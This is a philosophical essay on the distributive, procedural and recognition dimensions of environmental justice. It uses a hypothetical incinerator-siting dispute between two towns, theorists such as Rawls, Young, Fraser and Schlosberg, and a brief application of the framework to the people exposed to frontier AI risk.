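# Distributive, procedural and recognition justice as dimensions of environmental justice

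## The three dimensions and the question they raise about AI

Environmental justice is fairness in how environmental harms and benefits reach different groups of people, and also the name of a movement that demands it. The movement began in the United States in the 1980s with protests over toxic waste in Warren County, North Carolina, a poor and mostly African-American county, and activists in many other countries have since taken up the term. The OECD's *A primer on environmental justice* notes that the concept has no universal definition. Many theorists nonetheless divide it into three dimensions. Distributive justice addresses the complaint that some groups bear more than their share of the harm, procedural justice the complaint that they have little say in the decisions, and recognition justice the complaint that the institutions making those decisions do not treat them as equals.

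### One incinerator, two towns

Suppose a county must build a waste incinerator in one of two towns. Choosing where to put a hazardous or unwanted facility is called siting. Eastfield already has polluting plants, while Westfield has none. Each town has 10,000 residents, so the number of people who would live near the incinerator gives no reason to prefer either, and it will burn rubbish from both. If the county board picks Eastfield, what can the people there complain about?

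They can complain about their share. They already breathe smoke from the existing plants and will now breathe more, while Westfield gets rid of its rubbish and keeps its clean air. This is a complaint about distributive justice, which is fairness in who bears burdens and risks and who receives benefits. It depends on a comparison between the towns, not on how the board reached its decision. If the incinerator turned out to emit nothing harmful, most of the complaint would go away.

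The board also voted before it published its study of the emissions, and it held its only public hearing after the vote. Procedural justice is fairness in how decisions are made, including who is informed, heard and able to affect the result. Eastfield therefore has a second complaint. If the board had picked Westfield in the same secretive way, it would have spread the pollution more evenly, but Westfield's residents would still have had grounds to object to the vote.

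The last complaint is harder to isolate. Recognition justice is fairness in the standing that people and groups are given in institutions and social life, and misrecognition is the denial of equal standing or due respect. Suppose the county's planning map marks all of Eastfield as industrial land, as if nobody lived there, and officials have used that map for years. Now suppose the board publishes everything, listens to everyone, and puts the incinerator in Westfield, but goes on using the map. Eastfield has been heard and has avoided the incinerator, yet many people would say it still has something to complain of. A sceptic will answer that the map matters only because it makes Eastfield the likely choice next time, which would turn the complaint back into one about shares.

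International bodies now use definitions close to these, though the boundaries between the dimensions vary. In *Summary for Policymakers* (2022), a report of the United Nations' climate science panel, Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues take distributive justice to cover burdens and benefits among individuals, nations and generations, and procedural justice to cover who decides and who participates. Their definition of recognition includes basic respect, but also "robust engagement with and fair consideration of diverse cultures and perspectives". Engaging with people and considering their views is also a large part of a fair procedure. A researcher using that definition could count the late hearing in Eastfield as both a procedural and a recognition injustice, and would then find that the two go together partly because of how she had defined them.

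### From Rawls to Schlosberg

The three-part division grew out of criticism of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asked which principles free and rational people would accept from a starting position of equality. Behind a "veil of ignorance", these people do not know their own talents or place in society, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. The principles they choose assign basic rights and duties and determine how social benefits are divided. It is a little unfair to treat Rawls only as a theorist of distribution, because rights and duties are not obviously shares of anything. But his critics had some textual support, since he also described a conception of justice as, in the first instance, a standard for judging the distributive aspects of society's basic structure.

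The political theorist Iris Marion Young quoted that line against him. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she accepted that shares matter, and put supplying basic goods to severely deprived people first in any programme for a more just world. But she objected that theorists who look only at who has what take for granted the institutions that produce the pattern, and tend to miss three things: the power to make decisions, the division of labour, and culture. She also thought it a mistake to rescue the theory by adding power or self-respect to the list of goods. In her view, power is a relation between people, and talking about distributing it makes it look like a stock of things.

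One of her examples is very close to Eastfield. Citizens of a rural Massachusetts town organised against a huge hazardous waste plant, and argued in leaflets that state law had wronged the town by denying it the option to refuse. *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting* (Hunold and Young, 1998) seems to describe the same dispute in more detail. In December 1981 a state committee declared a site in West Warren "feasible and deserving" for a treatment plant. Residents had begun organising before the state approved the site, and by early 1982 their group, STOP IT, had supporters in more than twenty communities. They worried about spills on residential streets, gases from the incineration, and explosions. So the residents objected to the danger as well as to the state's power to impose it. Young's claim that the case concerns decision-making more than material shares reflects one part of their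 objection, though a purely distributive theory would probably have missed that part.

In *From Redistribution to Recognition* (1995), the critical theorist Nancy Fraser then distinguished cultural injustice from socioeconomic injustice. Socioeconomic injustice includes exploitation, confinement to badly paid work, and deprivation, and she lists exposure to environmental toxicity among the material inequalities. Cultural injustice includes having to live by another culture's patterns of interpretation, being invisible in one's own culture, and being routinely disparaged. The map of Eastfield would be a case of invisibility. She called the remedy for socioeconomic injustice redistribution and the remedy for cultural injustice recognition, which she later tied to social status rather than psychological injury.

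Fraser kept recognition and redistribution separate because a theorist who merges them cannot see a practical conflict between their remedies. Claims for recognition tend to affirm what is distinctive about a group, while claims for redistribution often aim to abolish the economic arrangements that make the group distinct. A group that suffers both injustices may therefore need remedies that work against each other. Fraser did not give political participation its own category, but suggested in a footnote that it could be treated as economic or cultural, depending on the context.

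The three-part account of environmental justice comes from the political scientist David Schlosberg. In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice* (2004), he argued that global movements for environmental justice want a fair distribution of environmental risk, recognition of the diversity of the people and experiences in affected communities, and participation in making environmental policy. He drew on Young and Fraser for the theory and on activist groups' statements for evidence that people demand all three. The OECD takes its three "key conceptual pillars" from the same article.

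### A checklist or three separate wrongs

People who use the three dimensions often fail to distinguish two claims. The modest claim is that the dimensions make a useful checklist. An official who asks how benefits and burdens are shared, how the decision was made, and whose standing is recognized will notice injustices that she would miss if she asked only about the first. The ambitious claim is that the dimensions identify three separate kinds of wrong, so no single principle explains them all, and correcting one does not by itself correct the others.

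The modest claim can be true even if the ambitious one is false. Suppose that all injustice is distributive, and that secret votes and dismissive maps matter only because they lead boards to put too many plants in one town. An auditor should still read the minutes and look at the maps, because she will find the cause of the next unfair distribution there. The checklist is therefore useful even without a theory of what the wrongs have in common.

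Suppose the county offers Eastfield enough money to make up for the smoke. That might settle the matter if unfair shares are the only wrong. But if exclusion from the decision is a separate wrong, the county still owes Eastfield something that no payment for the smoke can replace, perhaps a new vote after a proper hearing.

Theorists who defend separate wrongs usually hold one thing fixed, such as pay, and ask whether people would still object. Young writes that clerical workers who object to typing numbers all day at monitored speeds would still object if they earned $30,000 a year. She gives a similar example of an Ohio city where a major employer announces that its plant will close. People there snicker at talk of compensation because they deny that a private company should have the power to wreck a local economy. These examples show that the complaint is not about pay, but not that it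 falls outside distribution, since an opponent can reply that the company has an unfair share of power. Andrew Dobson, a theorist of green politics, holds that all justice is distributive, as Schlosberg reports. The philosopher Axel Honneth argues instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, that demands for better pay or basic goods are themselves demands for recognition. So a theorist who defends three separate wrongs must show that each complaint can arise without the others, and must also defeat both of these attempts to explain them by one principle.

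The founding texts make the ambitious claim less often than one might expect. In 1995 Fraser explicitly set aside the question of whether redistribution and recognition reduce to one another, and kept only a working distinction. She later went further. *Participatory parity and self-realisation*, which compares her theory with Honneth's, describes redistribution, recognition and representation in her account as three independent principles, all of which justice requires. Schlosberg is somewhere in between. He insists that recognition cannot be collapsed into distribution, yet he calls the three "interlinking, overlapping circles of concern" and reports that he could not find calls by indigenous groups for participation that were distinct from their calls for recognition. That finding fits the checklist well and counts mildly against three separate wrongs, though distinct wrongs can always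 occur together.

The OECD's wording is similarly ambiguous. The OECD describes fair procedure both as a means of correcting unequal shares and as an end in itself, but exclusion is a wrong of its own only if fair procedure is an end in itself. It also describes respect for a community's values and experiences as a precondition of fair shares and fair procedures, which leaves unclear whether such respect is a third part of justice or only a cause of the other two.

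### The people exposed to frontier AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop what it does.

Which of the three complaints can the people exposed to this risk make? An argument by Hunold and Young helps extend the discussion from incinerators to AI. They hold that imposing a risk on citizens who have not taken part in the siting process is prima facie unjust, meaning unjust unless some weightier consideration justifies it. They also argue that an account limited to shares is incomplete even for siting, because it does not examine how people decide the shares. If they are right, people could have a complaint about a risk that falls on everyone equally, even before any harm occurs. They would have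 much less to complain of if procedure mattered only as a route to fair shares. Whether the three dimensions are a checklist or separate wrongs therefore matters more for AI than for Eastfield, where the shares are plainly unequal.

The argument was about facilities in particular places, and it does not automatically apply to AI. An incinerator in Eastfield leaves Westfield unharmed, but a severe failure of an AI system might harm everyone, so it is unclear with whom the exposed should compare themselves. The county board governs both towns and is accountable to both, whereas a company that develops an AI system does not govern the people its system might harm, many of whom live in other countries. As for recognition, the people exposed to the risk do not as a whole share a history of disrespect, as the people of a poor town or an indigenous people may, although particular groups among them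 may well have one.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An invented case such as the two towns can show that one complaint is possible without another, but not how often real authorities behave like the county board. It also relies on judgements that some readers will not share.

We can learn from activists' demands which complaints people make, and which they make together, but not whether those complaints are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mediocre painter who expects others to treat him as a genius and feels slighted when they don't, although nobody has wronged him. People who have adapted to poor treatment, on the other hand, may not register it as disrespect. Both protest and silence are therefore imperfect guides to whether people are being treated unjustly.

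Experiments and surveys share this limit, but unlike protest documents, they can test whether treatment itself affects how people respond. An experimenter can keep the outcome the same and vary only how people are treated. A difference in their responses would be good evidence that people care about procedure for more than its results. Showing that bad procedure wrongs them would still require a moral argument.

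Court rulings show which complaints a legal system can turn into claims that a judge can remedy. Judges answer the questions that the law and the parties put to them, so a community that loses can still have suffered an injustice. A community that wins on procedure may have cared mostly about respect, and its lawyers may have chosen the procedural claim because it was the most likely to succeed.

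Research on energy, climate and data systems already in use tests whether the checklist helps beyond waste sites. A study can show that asking about procedure or standing revealed a problem that did not appear in figures on cost or exposure. It is weak evidence that the three dimensions are separate wrongs, because researchers who start with three headings will tend to sort their findings under them. Data systems are the closest of these cases to AI, but people can already observe what those systems do to them, while much of frontier AI risk concerns harms that have not happened. Evidence about how those harms would be distributed has to come from forecasts.

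## Standards for a fair share of risk and a fair decision

When the people of Eastfield say that they bear more than their share, they have chosen, perhaps without noticing, a burden to count, a set of people or groups to compare, and a standard for the shares to meet. Someone who makes any of these choices differently can find nothing unfair about the same incinerator.

### Choosing the burden and the groups

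Facilities are the easiest thing to count, but the result depends on which ones a researcher includes. *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* (Been, 1993) reviews the American evidence on siting as it stood in the early 1990s. A 1987 national study of commercial hazardous waste facilities by the United Church of Christ found that, excluding landfills, people of colour made up nearly twice as large a share of the population in areas with one working facility as in areas with none. The difference was slight for uncontrolled sites, such as abandoned dumps. About 57% of African Americans and Latinos lived in an area with such a site, compared with about 54% of white people. These figures measure slightly different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a researcher who had counted only uncontrolled sites would have found little inequality.

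One could also object to counting burdens alone. Every government decision, from taxation to policing, benefits some neighbourhoods more than others, so perhaps Eastfield has low taxes and a good library to offset its smoke. Been takes this objection seriously and challenges advocates of fair siting to explain why they consider only unwanted facilities. I think they have a fairly good answer when the burden is a risk of death, since the person who dies early and the person who enjoys the library may well be different people.

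Whether a share of risk looks fair also depends on which groups are compared. In 1983 the US General Accounting Office studied four hazardous waste landfills in the Southeast. One stood in part of a county that was 38% African American, but the areas within four miles of the landfill were between 69% and 92% African American. An official who used the larger area would have missed most of the disparity.

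The comparison is harder still because neighbourhoods change over time. Poor people may move to a neighbourhood because a plant has already made the housing cheap, and Been finds that the evidence does not show that siting decisions caused the patterns researchers observed. Even a fair distribution could become unfair as richer residents moved away. She does not think this defeats the case for fair siting, because some reforms apply only to future decisions and do not require proof that earlier ones were illegitimate. Eastfield's residents can therefore object to another plant without showing that previous boards wronged them, although they would probably need to show more to claim damages for the smoke they already breathe.

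### Three standards and three sites

An example shows how much depends on the standard when the other two choices are fixed. The burden is each resident's lifetime risk of dying from the pollution, and the comparison is between the two towns. Eastfield and Westfield each have 10,000 residents. Existing plants give each Eastfield resident a risk of 2 in 1,000, while Westfield residents have a risk of 0. A single incinerator would add 1 in 1,000 in whichever town hosts it. The county could instead build a smaller plant in each town, but these burn less cleanly for their size and would add 0.6 in 1,000 in both. The cheapest option is a single plant in Eastfield.

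| Option | Eastfield's risk per 1,000 | Westfield's risk per 1,000 | Added expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plant in Eastfield | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| One plant in Westfield | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Two smaller plants | 2.6 | 0.6 | 12 |

A single plant exposes 10,000 people to an extra risk of death of 1 in 1,000, which means 10 extra deaths on average. Two plants expose 20,000 people to an extra risk of 0.6 in 1,000, which means 12 extra deaths on average.

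Three boards can agree on every number in the table and still choose different options. A board that wants the lowest cost builds in Eastfield. This choice also minimizes expected deaths, since a single plant causes 10 in either town and cost only breaks the tie. A board that wants equal new burdens builds the two smaller plants and accepts two more expected deaths. A board that gives priority to the worst off builds in Westfield, because the risk to Eastfield's residents then stays at 2 in 1,000 instead of rising to 2.6 or 3.

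I don't think any of the standards is obviously right. Under the lowest-cost standard, a site can be cheap because the people nearby cannot afford to fight it. Been quotes a 1984 report in which consultants told California's waste authorities that richer neighbourhoods have better resources for opposing a facility, and recommended looking for poorer ones. If legal delays and protests count as costs, a board that minimises cost will tend to choose poorer neighbourhoods even if its members don't know of the consultants' advice.

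The standard of equal new burdens has the opposite problem, because it ignores the risk of 2 in 1,000 that Eastfield already bears. A defender might say that a county board cannot correct a town's whole history every time it builds something. That seems reasonable if Eastfield wanted its existing plants and benefited from them, but much less so if earlier boards forced them on the town.

In this example, priority to the worst off is easy to confuse with equality of total risk, because building in Westfield also leaves the smallest gap between the towns. But suppose the county could put a dirtier incinerator in Westfield, one that adds 2 in 1,000. Both towns would then face the same risk, but there would be 20 expected deaths instead of 10, and nobody in Eastfield would be any safer. Someone who gives priority to the worst off has no reason to want the dirtier plant. In *Environmental Justice*,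 her review of a 2002 book of that name by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, McShane makes this objection to defining the movement's aim as equalising burdens, since a government could equalise them by polluting everyone as badly as those who now suffer most.

However, strict priority also has odd results. If the only plant available for Westfield added a risk of 1.9 in 1,000, Eastfield would still be the worse-off town, and the board would still have to build in Westfield. That would mean 19 expected deaths, compared with 12 from the two smaller plants. Most people who favour the worst off would presumably take the total number of deaths into account before this point, but they would then need to say how much extra weight Eastfield gets.

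There are other possible standards. Been discusses seven theories of fair siting, and under some of them the board would not have to move the plant. It could build in Eastfield and have Westfield pay for the damage. It could practise "progressive siting", in which richer neighbourhoods take more facilities or pay more of the damages, so the answer would depend on the towns' incomes. Or it could just avoid intentional discrimination against people of colour, a standard that all three options might meet.

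Another of her theories requires the people who benefit from a facility to bear its burdens. According to *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, published by the US National Academies, people widely assume that a fair distribution matches harms to benefits, though this may not be the most compelling principle. Both towns will send their rubbish to the incinerator, so the principle supports either two plants or a payment from Westfield. It takes Eastfield's existing risk into account only if Westfield also benefited from the older plants.

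Legislators have picked different standards too. New York City adopted criteria in 1990 under which every borough, and every community within it, should bear its fair share of undesirable facilities. In 1993 Congresswoman Cardiss Collins sponsored a bill that would have required officials to reject new waste facilities in any community that already had certain kinds of facilities and was disproportionately poor or minority. If Eastfield met that description, the bill would have ruled it out at once, whereas the words "fair share" leave open whether the board should count the plants already there. Been concludes, rightly it seems, that one cannot judge a siting proposal without first identifying the idea of fairness behind it.

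All of this assumes that the county needs an incinerator. Antadze, in *Examining the Role of Substantive Justice in Planning Controversial Facilities*, studied the planning of three waste incineration plants in Canada and found that people's positions depended partly on whether they thought the project was fair regardless of its location. A resident who thinks the county should produce less rubbish can agree that Westfield is the fairest of the three options and still oppose building an incinerator there. Because a distributive standard can only rank the options under consideration, it matters who chooses those options.

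### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

A board may be able to avoid the argument over standards by finding a procedure that everyone accepts, depending on how that procedure relates to a just outcome. Rawls distinguished three possible relationships in *A Theory of Justice*.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure guaranteed to reach it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people should share equally. The person who cuts it takes the last slice, so he makes the slices equal to get as much as he can. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure guaranteed to meet it. A criminal court should convict a defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

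Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because they reached it by fair bets. But they must actually make the bets, since nobody can justify taking his neighbour's money on the ground that he might have won it. Krütli (2015) describes procedural theories more generally as holding that any outcome of a fair allocation procedure is just.

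Most real siting procedures are imperfect at best. If priority to the worst off is the right standard, the incinerator belongs in Westfield, but a board that publishes everything and listens to everyone can still mistakenly choose Eastfield. A coin toss between the two towns would come closest to pure procedural justice.

The coin toss gives every resident of both towns a lower expected risk than the two smaller plants would. Before the toss, each town has an even chance of getting the single plant, so each resident's expected extra risk is 0.5 in 1,000 instead of 0.6, and the county expects 10 extra deaths instead of 12. After the toss, however, one town has the whole burden and the other has none. Someone who wants equal new burdens must therefore decide whether she cares about equal chances of a burden or about the burdens people end up with, and I don't see an easy way to settle this.

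Eastfield can also object that a coin toss treats the towns as if they started from the same place. The county could weight the coin in Eastfield's favour, but to choose the weights it would need to know how much the existing risk of 2 in 1,000 should count, which is the disagreement it was trying to avoid. A lottery makes the result fair only if people already agree that their claims are equal, or agree on how unequal they are.

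### Conditions for a just siting process

Hunold and Young think that democratic procedures are likely to produce the most just results when the discussion follows specific norms and includes the right people. In Rawls's terms this is imperfect procedural justice, because it assumes that some results are more just than others and that a good procedure tends to lead to them. Their claim above, that imposing risks on people who had no part in the decision is in itself prima facie unjust, would hold even if democratic procedures led to no better results than a well-informed expert's decision. Whether procedure matters apart from its outcomes is contested.

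They propose procedural conditions for how people take part in such a process and substantive conditions for what they get to discuss, and apply them to the siting of a landfill in Switzerland. Hunold (2004) later used the same two headings in *Procedural and Substantive Criteria for Democratic Siting Justice*. His procedural criteria include social inclusiveness, consultation over time, and equality in decision-making. As substantive criteria, he lists a large unit of review, the nature of the facility, alternative methods, and fairness.

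The county board would fail the procedural criteria because it held only one hearing, after the vote. Moving the hearing to the week before the vote would help, but it would not amount to consultation over time or give the residents an equal part in the decision. The board would also fail the substantive criteria, because it had settled on an incinerator and two possible towns before anyone else could speak. Even a long and polite discussion would have left out recycling, other technologies, and the rest of the county. A large unit of review presumably means looking at a whole region's waste, so that residents can ask why the choice came down to Eastfield and Westfield.

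Shrader-Frechette's principle of prima facie political equality also has a distributive and a participative component. The distributive component is a presumption in favour of equality, under which "only different or unequal treatment requires justification". The participative component requires norms that guarantee people an equal opportunity for consideration in decisions. McShane complains, with some justification, that Shrader-Frechette's book never states the principle clearly.

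The presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people unequally. By contrast, Been explains that American communities that sued over siting decisions under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection had to prove that officials intended to discriminate, and that they kept losing. Under Shrader-Frechette's principle, Eastfield would not need to prove anything about the board's motives. The board would have to give a good reason for the difference in treatment, and Eastfield would win if the evidence were too weak to support one.

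The presumption can be applied only after choosing a distributive standard, because the standard determines which treatment counts as unequal. If the board looks at new burdens, two smaller plants are the equal option, and it must justify putting a single plant in either town. If it looks at total risk, building in Westfield comes closest to equality, and the board must justify either alternative. On Shrader-Frechette's account of equality, treatment may vary with the strength of people's claims, which can depend on merit, compensation they are due, special needs, or society's interest in providing incentives. Eastfield could appeal to compensation or need, and the board could answer that society has an interest in cheap waste disposal. The principle permits both arguments, and I cannot find a rule for weighing them in McShane's account.

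Shrader-Frechette borrows a standard for participation from medical ethics. She argues that it is wrong to expose people to environmental hazards without their free and informed consent, which requires that they have the relevant information about the risks, can understand and use it, are not coerced, and are competent to make autonomous decisions. She applies this standard to a uranium enrichment plant that a company proposed to build in rural Louisiana. Residents did not get important information about the selection criteria, the facility, its risks, or the alternatives, and some of the communities most likely to suffer the effects had no part in the process. She also argues that local people were so poor that their economic need amounted to coercion.

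A company could correct the first two failures by publishing its documents and inviting the neighbours. The argument from poverty is more troublesome. If severe need invalidates consent, a poor town cannot validly accept a plant, even on generous terms and when its residents want the jobs, while a rich town can. That would give poor people less control over their own land. But if need never matters, developers can keep making offers to the people least able to refuse them. Perhaps the county should relieve the need before asking for consent. In another of her cases, a proposal to store nuclear waste on Mescalero Apache land, opponents also received threats, which makes the charge of coercion much easier to accept.

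Shrader-Frechette notes that the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would put future generations at risk, and that they cannot consent because they do not exist yet. If their consent were strictly necessary, no country could store long-lived waste anywhere, including in the places where it sits today. But the requirement for consent is only prima facie, so a government may impose the risk if it has a strong enough justification. The question is then what justification would be strong enough.

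### Four powers that people call participation

Officials use the word "participation" for at least four different powers. Asking what happens if everyone in Eastfield opposes the plant helps to tell them apart.

If the board only informs Eastfield, it publishes the emissions study and the date of the vote. Residents can prepare for the plant, sell their houses, or complain to a newspaper, but the board has no duty to hear them. If the board consults residents, it must listen to them before it decides, but it may still build the plant. Psychologists call the opportunity to be heard "voice" and have run experiments on how much people value it. If the county shares authority, Eastfield's delegates get votes on the siting committee, though they may be outvoted. If Eastfield holds a veto, it can stop the plant by refusing it.

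These four powers do not form a simple ranking, because a town could have a veto but no information, and might then block a harmless plant or accept a deadly one. The other three powers are therefore worth little without information, but information alone gives a town no control over the decision. Formats also differ in which power they offer. The US National Academies' report *Public Participation* describes citizen juries, citizen panels and consensus conferences as variations on the advisory committee. An agency could run an excellent citizen jury and then ignore its advice. The report contrasts these formats with more collaborative ones, in which agencies and citizen groups may commit to making decisions together, usually over a relatively long time.

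Shrader-Frechette's participative component seems to me to contain several of these powers at once. Her "equal opportunity for consideration" could mean no more than consultation. She also wants the deliberation of stakeholders and experts to have equal weight, which sounds like shared authority. Finally, she wants citizens to have the same rights to consent as medical patients, which gives them a veto, since a patient can refuse an operation even if every doctor recommends it. McShane points out that Shrader-Frechette does not explain in the book what equal weight or equal opportunity for consideration would involve, but adds that this matters little in the cases she discusses. That is because the authorities in those cases failed even to inform people properly. The omission would matter a great deal for a county that had informed and consulted everyone and still faced a refusal.

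Some recent proposals offer communities a veto. In Keystone Policy Center's *Creating the Conditions and Capacity for Communities to Confidently Participate*, consent-based siting lets a community veto a project or negotiate an agreement with enough benefits to suit its interests and values. The approach began with nuclear waste in the United States.

### If every town can refuse

The comparison with medicine fails in an important way, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly bears the consequences herself, while a town that refuses an incinerator may send it to the next town or leave everybody without one.

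Suppose both towns have a veto, and that if the county builds nothing, people will burn rubbish in their gardens and add 1 in 1,000 to the risk in both places. That means 20 expected deaths, more than under any option in the table. Both towns would be safer with the two smaller plants than with none, but each might hold out for a plant in the other town until the county gives up. If one gives way, it will probably be the town that needs money more. Even with vetoes, the plant could then end up in the poorer town, with that town's signed agreement.

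This is a strong objection to a veto, but the evidence suggests that voluntary siting fails for reasons besides the selfishness of towns. In *Conflicting Views on Fair Siting*, Linnerooth-Bayer and Fitzgerald argue that its record is disappointing because many of the key actors do not consider it legitimate or fair. Some people like bargaining over a mutually beneficial deal, while others want a more authoritative process that relies on experts. If they are right, a higher payment will not win over everyone, because some opponents object to settling the matter by payment. They recommend a process that compromises between the rival ideas of fairness without abandoning any of them. Hunold grants that residents tend to take voluntary proposals seriously, but argues that such methods neglect questions of justice and democracy.

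Rationing vetoes is one way to keep them without the deadlock. In another theory Been describes, every community gets the same number of vetoes and uses them to bid against other communities to exclude a facility. A town that uses vetoes to keep out an incinerator has fewer left for the next landfill, so it cannot refuse everything. Bidding with vetoes is also fairer to Eastfield than bidding with money, since both towns start with the same number. But it again treats the towns as having equal claims, and Eastfield could reasonably ask for extra vetoes because of the plants it already has.

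Deliberative democrats, who want decisions to come out of reasoned discussion among the people affected, can instead reply that the towns should work out a proposal together, rather than answer yes or no to a finished one as they do in the objection. A delegate from Westfield who says only "not here" gives Eastfield no reason to agree. She has to offer a criterion that Eastfield could also accept, and once the delegates adopt one, such as priority to the worst off, it may select her own town.

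Webler, Kastenholz and Renn, in *Public Participation in Impact Assessment*, use the siting of a municipal waste facility in the Swiss canton of Aargau to show how "cooperative discourse", their method for reaching consensus, can help communities with both diverse and common interests agree on collective action to solve a shared problem. Renn, Webler and Kastenholz (1996), in *Procedural and Substantive Fairness in Landfill Siting*, describe a Swiss landfill process with checks for competence and substantive fairness. These checks suggest that agreement alone does not make a result fair, so this is not pure procedural justice. I would not put too much weight on the Swiss experience, because the people who developed the method also wrote these accounts, and a successful case would not tell us how often such discussions end in agreement.

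The more serious problem is what to do when the delegates don't agree. If the process requires consensus, any delegate can block a decision, which restores the veto. If a majority decides, the other towns can outvote Eastfield. If the county board decides, everyone knows this from the start, and whichever town the board prefers has less reason to compromise. A deliberative process therefore still needs a rule for disagreement. I think the reply refutes the claim that participation must lead to deadlock, but it does so by replacing an unconditional local veto with shared authority.

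In *Implementing Structured Participation for Regional Level Waste Management Planning*, Schneider, Oppermann and Renn apply structured participation to a whole region, where the unwanted effects of waste treatment fall on a small area. Rippe and Schaber object that many environmental problems need regional or national regulation, and argue against making citizen panels a national institution. They expect direct democracy to produce more reasonable and competent solutions. The disagreement about formats continues. In *Introduction*, Renn, Webler and Schweizer (2025) argue that deliberative participation is critically important, but they present a book in which an advocate and a critic assess each of eight formats.

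Direct democracy would end the deadlock, but it could leave Eastfield with a risk of 3 in 1,000. Suppose the county has another 30,000 residents outside the two towns, and most of them vote for the cheapest site. Eastfield's residents would then bear that risk despite having full information, a chance to argue their case and an equal vote. Before holding the vote, the county could prevent this by barring new plants from any town above a certain level of risk, much as Collins's bill would have barred them from some communities that already had facilities.

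## Recognition as equal status or as respect for identity

A rule that kept new plants out of Eastfield would not change the county's planning map, which marks the whole town as industrial land. Recognition theorists would agree that something is wrong with the map, but they explain it in two ways. On the identity model, misrecognition damages a person's or group's relation to itself, so the map is wrong if residents come to think they hardly matter because officials treat them as absent. On the status model, the map is wrong if it helps keep residents from taking part in social life as equals, regardless of how it affects their feelings.

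A harder case concerns knowledge. Suppose a people has fished a river for centuries, and a state agency decides how much water a mine upstream may take. The people know that the fish spawn in a side channel, which runs dry when the river falls below a certain rock. The agency holds its hearings on time and lets everyone speak. But under its manual, only gauge readings and published studies count as evidence about the river, so the staff file what the people tell them under "community sentiment". The agency leaves enough water in the river for other reasons, and the fish are unharmed. Has the agency wronged anyone?

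### The identity model from Hegel to Honneth

The identity model starts from the idea that nobody becomes a self alone. Hegel describes two people who fight until one becomes the master and the other his slave. As the Dene political theorist Coulthard explains in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), the master wanted another free person to acknowledge him, but he is acknowledged only by someone he does not regard as free. The slave discovers his independence through his work. For Hegel, neither can be fully free unless each recognises the other.

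The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so a society that keeps showing a minority group a contemptible picture of itself can teach the group's members to hate themselves. He therefore called recognition a "vital human need". He suggested self-government for Indigenous peoples in Canada, perhaps through a new kind of jurisdiction with less power than a province, so that they could preserve their cultures.

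Honneth divides recognition into three forms, each of which supports a different part of a healthy identity. The summary by van Uffelen (2022), in *Revisiting recognition in energy justice*, a study of how energy researchers use the term, also gives the injury that belongs to each:

- Love means strong emotional attachments among a few people. Someone who can rely on it gains self-confidence and can bear to be alone, while someone who goes without it lacks that confidence.
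- Rights express the equal dignity and autonomy of everyone under the law. They support self-respect, and people who lack them may feel less than fully human.
- Esteem is appreciation for what a person contributes to society. It supports self-esteem, and people who are denied it may feel that their work, knowledge or opinions are worth little.

These forms help specify what the agency has done. Barring the people from its hearings would have injured their self-respect. Because the agency let them speak and then disregarded what they know, it more likely injured their self-esteem. Although no state can owe anyone affection, love still bears on justice because a state can destroy the conditions for it, as Canada did when it took Aboriginal children from their families, a policy that Coulthard calls theft.

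### Fraser's status model

Fraser (1996), in *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics*, accepted that misrecognition is a serious injustice but located it in institutions rather than in people's minds. She argued that it arises from institutionalised patterns of cultural value, which are shared judgements about who and what deserves respect that have become part of law, medicine, schooling, welfare rules or everyday custom. When these patterns mark a category of people as less worthy than others, and those people therefore cannot deal with others as full partners in social life, they are subordinated. For Fraser, the injustice is this subordination, so an official's private contempt is not enough on its own.

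Fraser's standard is participatory parity, which requires social arrangements that let all adults interact as peers. She thinks equal legal rights are necessary for parity but not sufficient, and adds two conditions. First, people need enough material resources to be independent and have a voice. This rules out deprivation, exploitation and gross disparities in wealth, income and leisure, though she leaves open how much inequality is too much. Second, institutional norms must express equal respect for everyone and give everyone an equal chance to earn esteem. A Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi meets only the first condition, while a skilled white worker who loses his job because of a speculative merger meets only the second.

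Parity is broader than procedural justice, although the two are easily confused because both concern participation. Van Uffelen points out that parity covers raising one's hand in class and sitting on a bus as well as political decisions. Fraser allows that unfair decision rules, such as winner-takes-all elections that leave a lasting minority without a voice, may be a further obstacle to parity. Counting poverty, disrespect and unfair decision rules as obstacles to parity gives something close to the three dimensions of environmental justice, but with a single standard behind all three. This is in slight tension with the ambitious claim that no single principle explains them, even though Fraser denies that distribution and recognition reduce to each other.

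Environmental researchers can use the two conditions directly. *It is Laced With Faults* applies them to American Indian claims during the Yucca Mountain siting process and finds obstacles to public participation under both.

Fraser (1995) lists three cultural injustices: cultural domination, nonrecognition and disrespect. The agency's manual might be a case of cultural domination, because the people do not share the standards it sets for what counts as knowledge of the river. Eastfield's invisibility on the map is nonrecognition. The agency would show disrespect if its brochures mocked fishermen as superstitious.

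However, Zurn (2003) argues in *Identity or Status?* that on Fraser's later view none of these counts as misrecognition unless it is built into institutions. His example is Italian Americans. Demeaning stereotypes about them may survive but perhaps no longer keep them from taking part in American life as equals.

Fraser has several reasons for leaving psychology out. Locating the injustice in the victims' damaged minds comes close to blaming them, and locating it in prejudiced minds seems to call for policing beliefs. Claims of justice would also depend on a psychological theory that might be false. People also disagree about the good life. A monk who regards self-esteem as vanity has no reason to accept a theory on which justice protects it, but he can agree that institutions should not shut people out. Fraser also objects that Honneth's theory seems to give everyone a right to esteem, which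 would make esteem meaningless. On her view, the fishermen are entitled only to a fair chance of earning the agency's esteem.

### The river under each model

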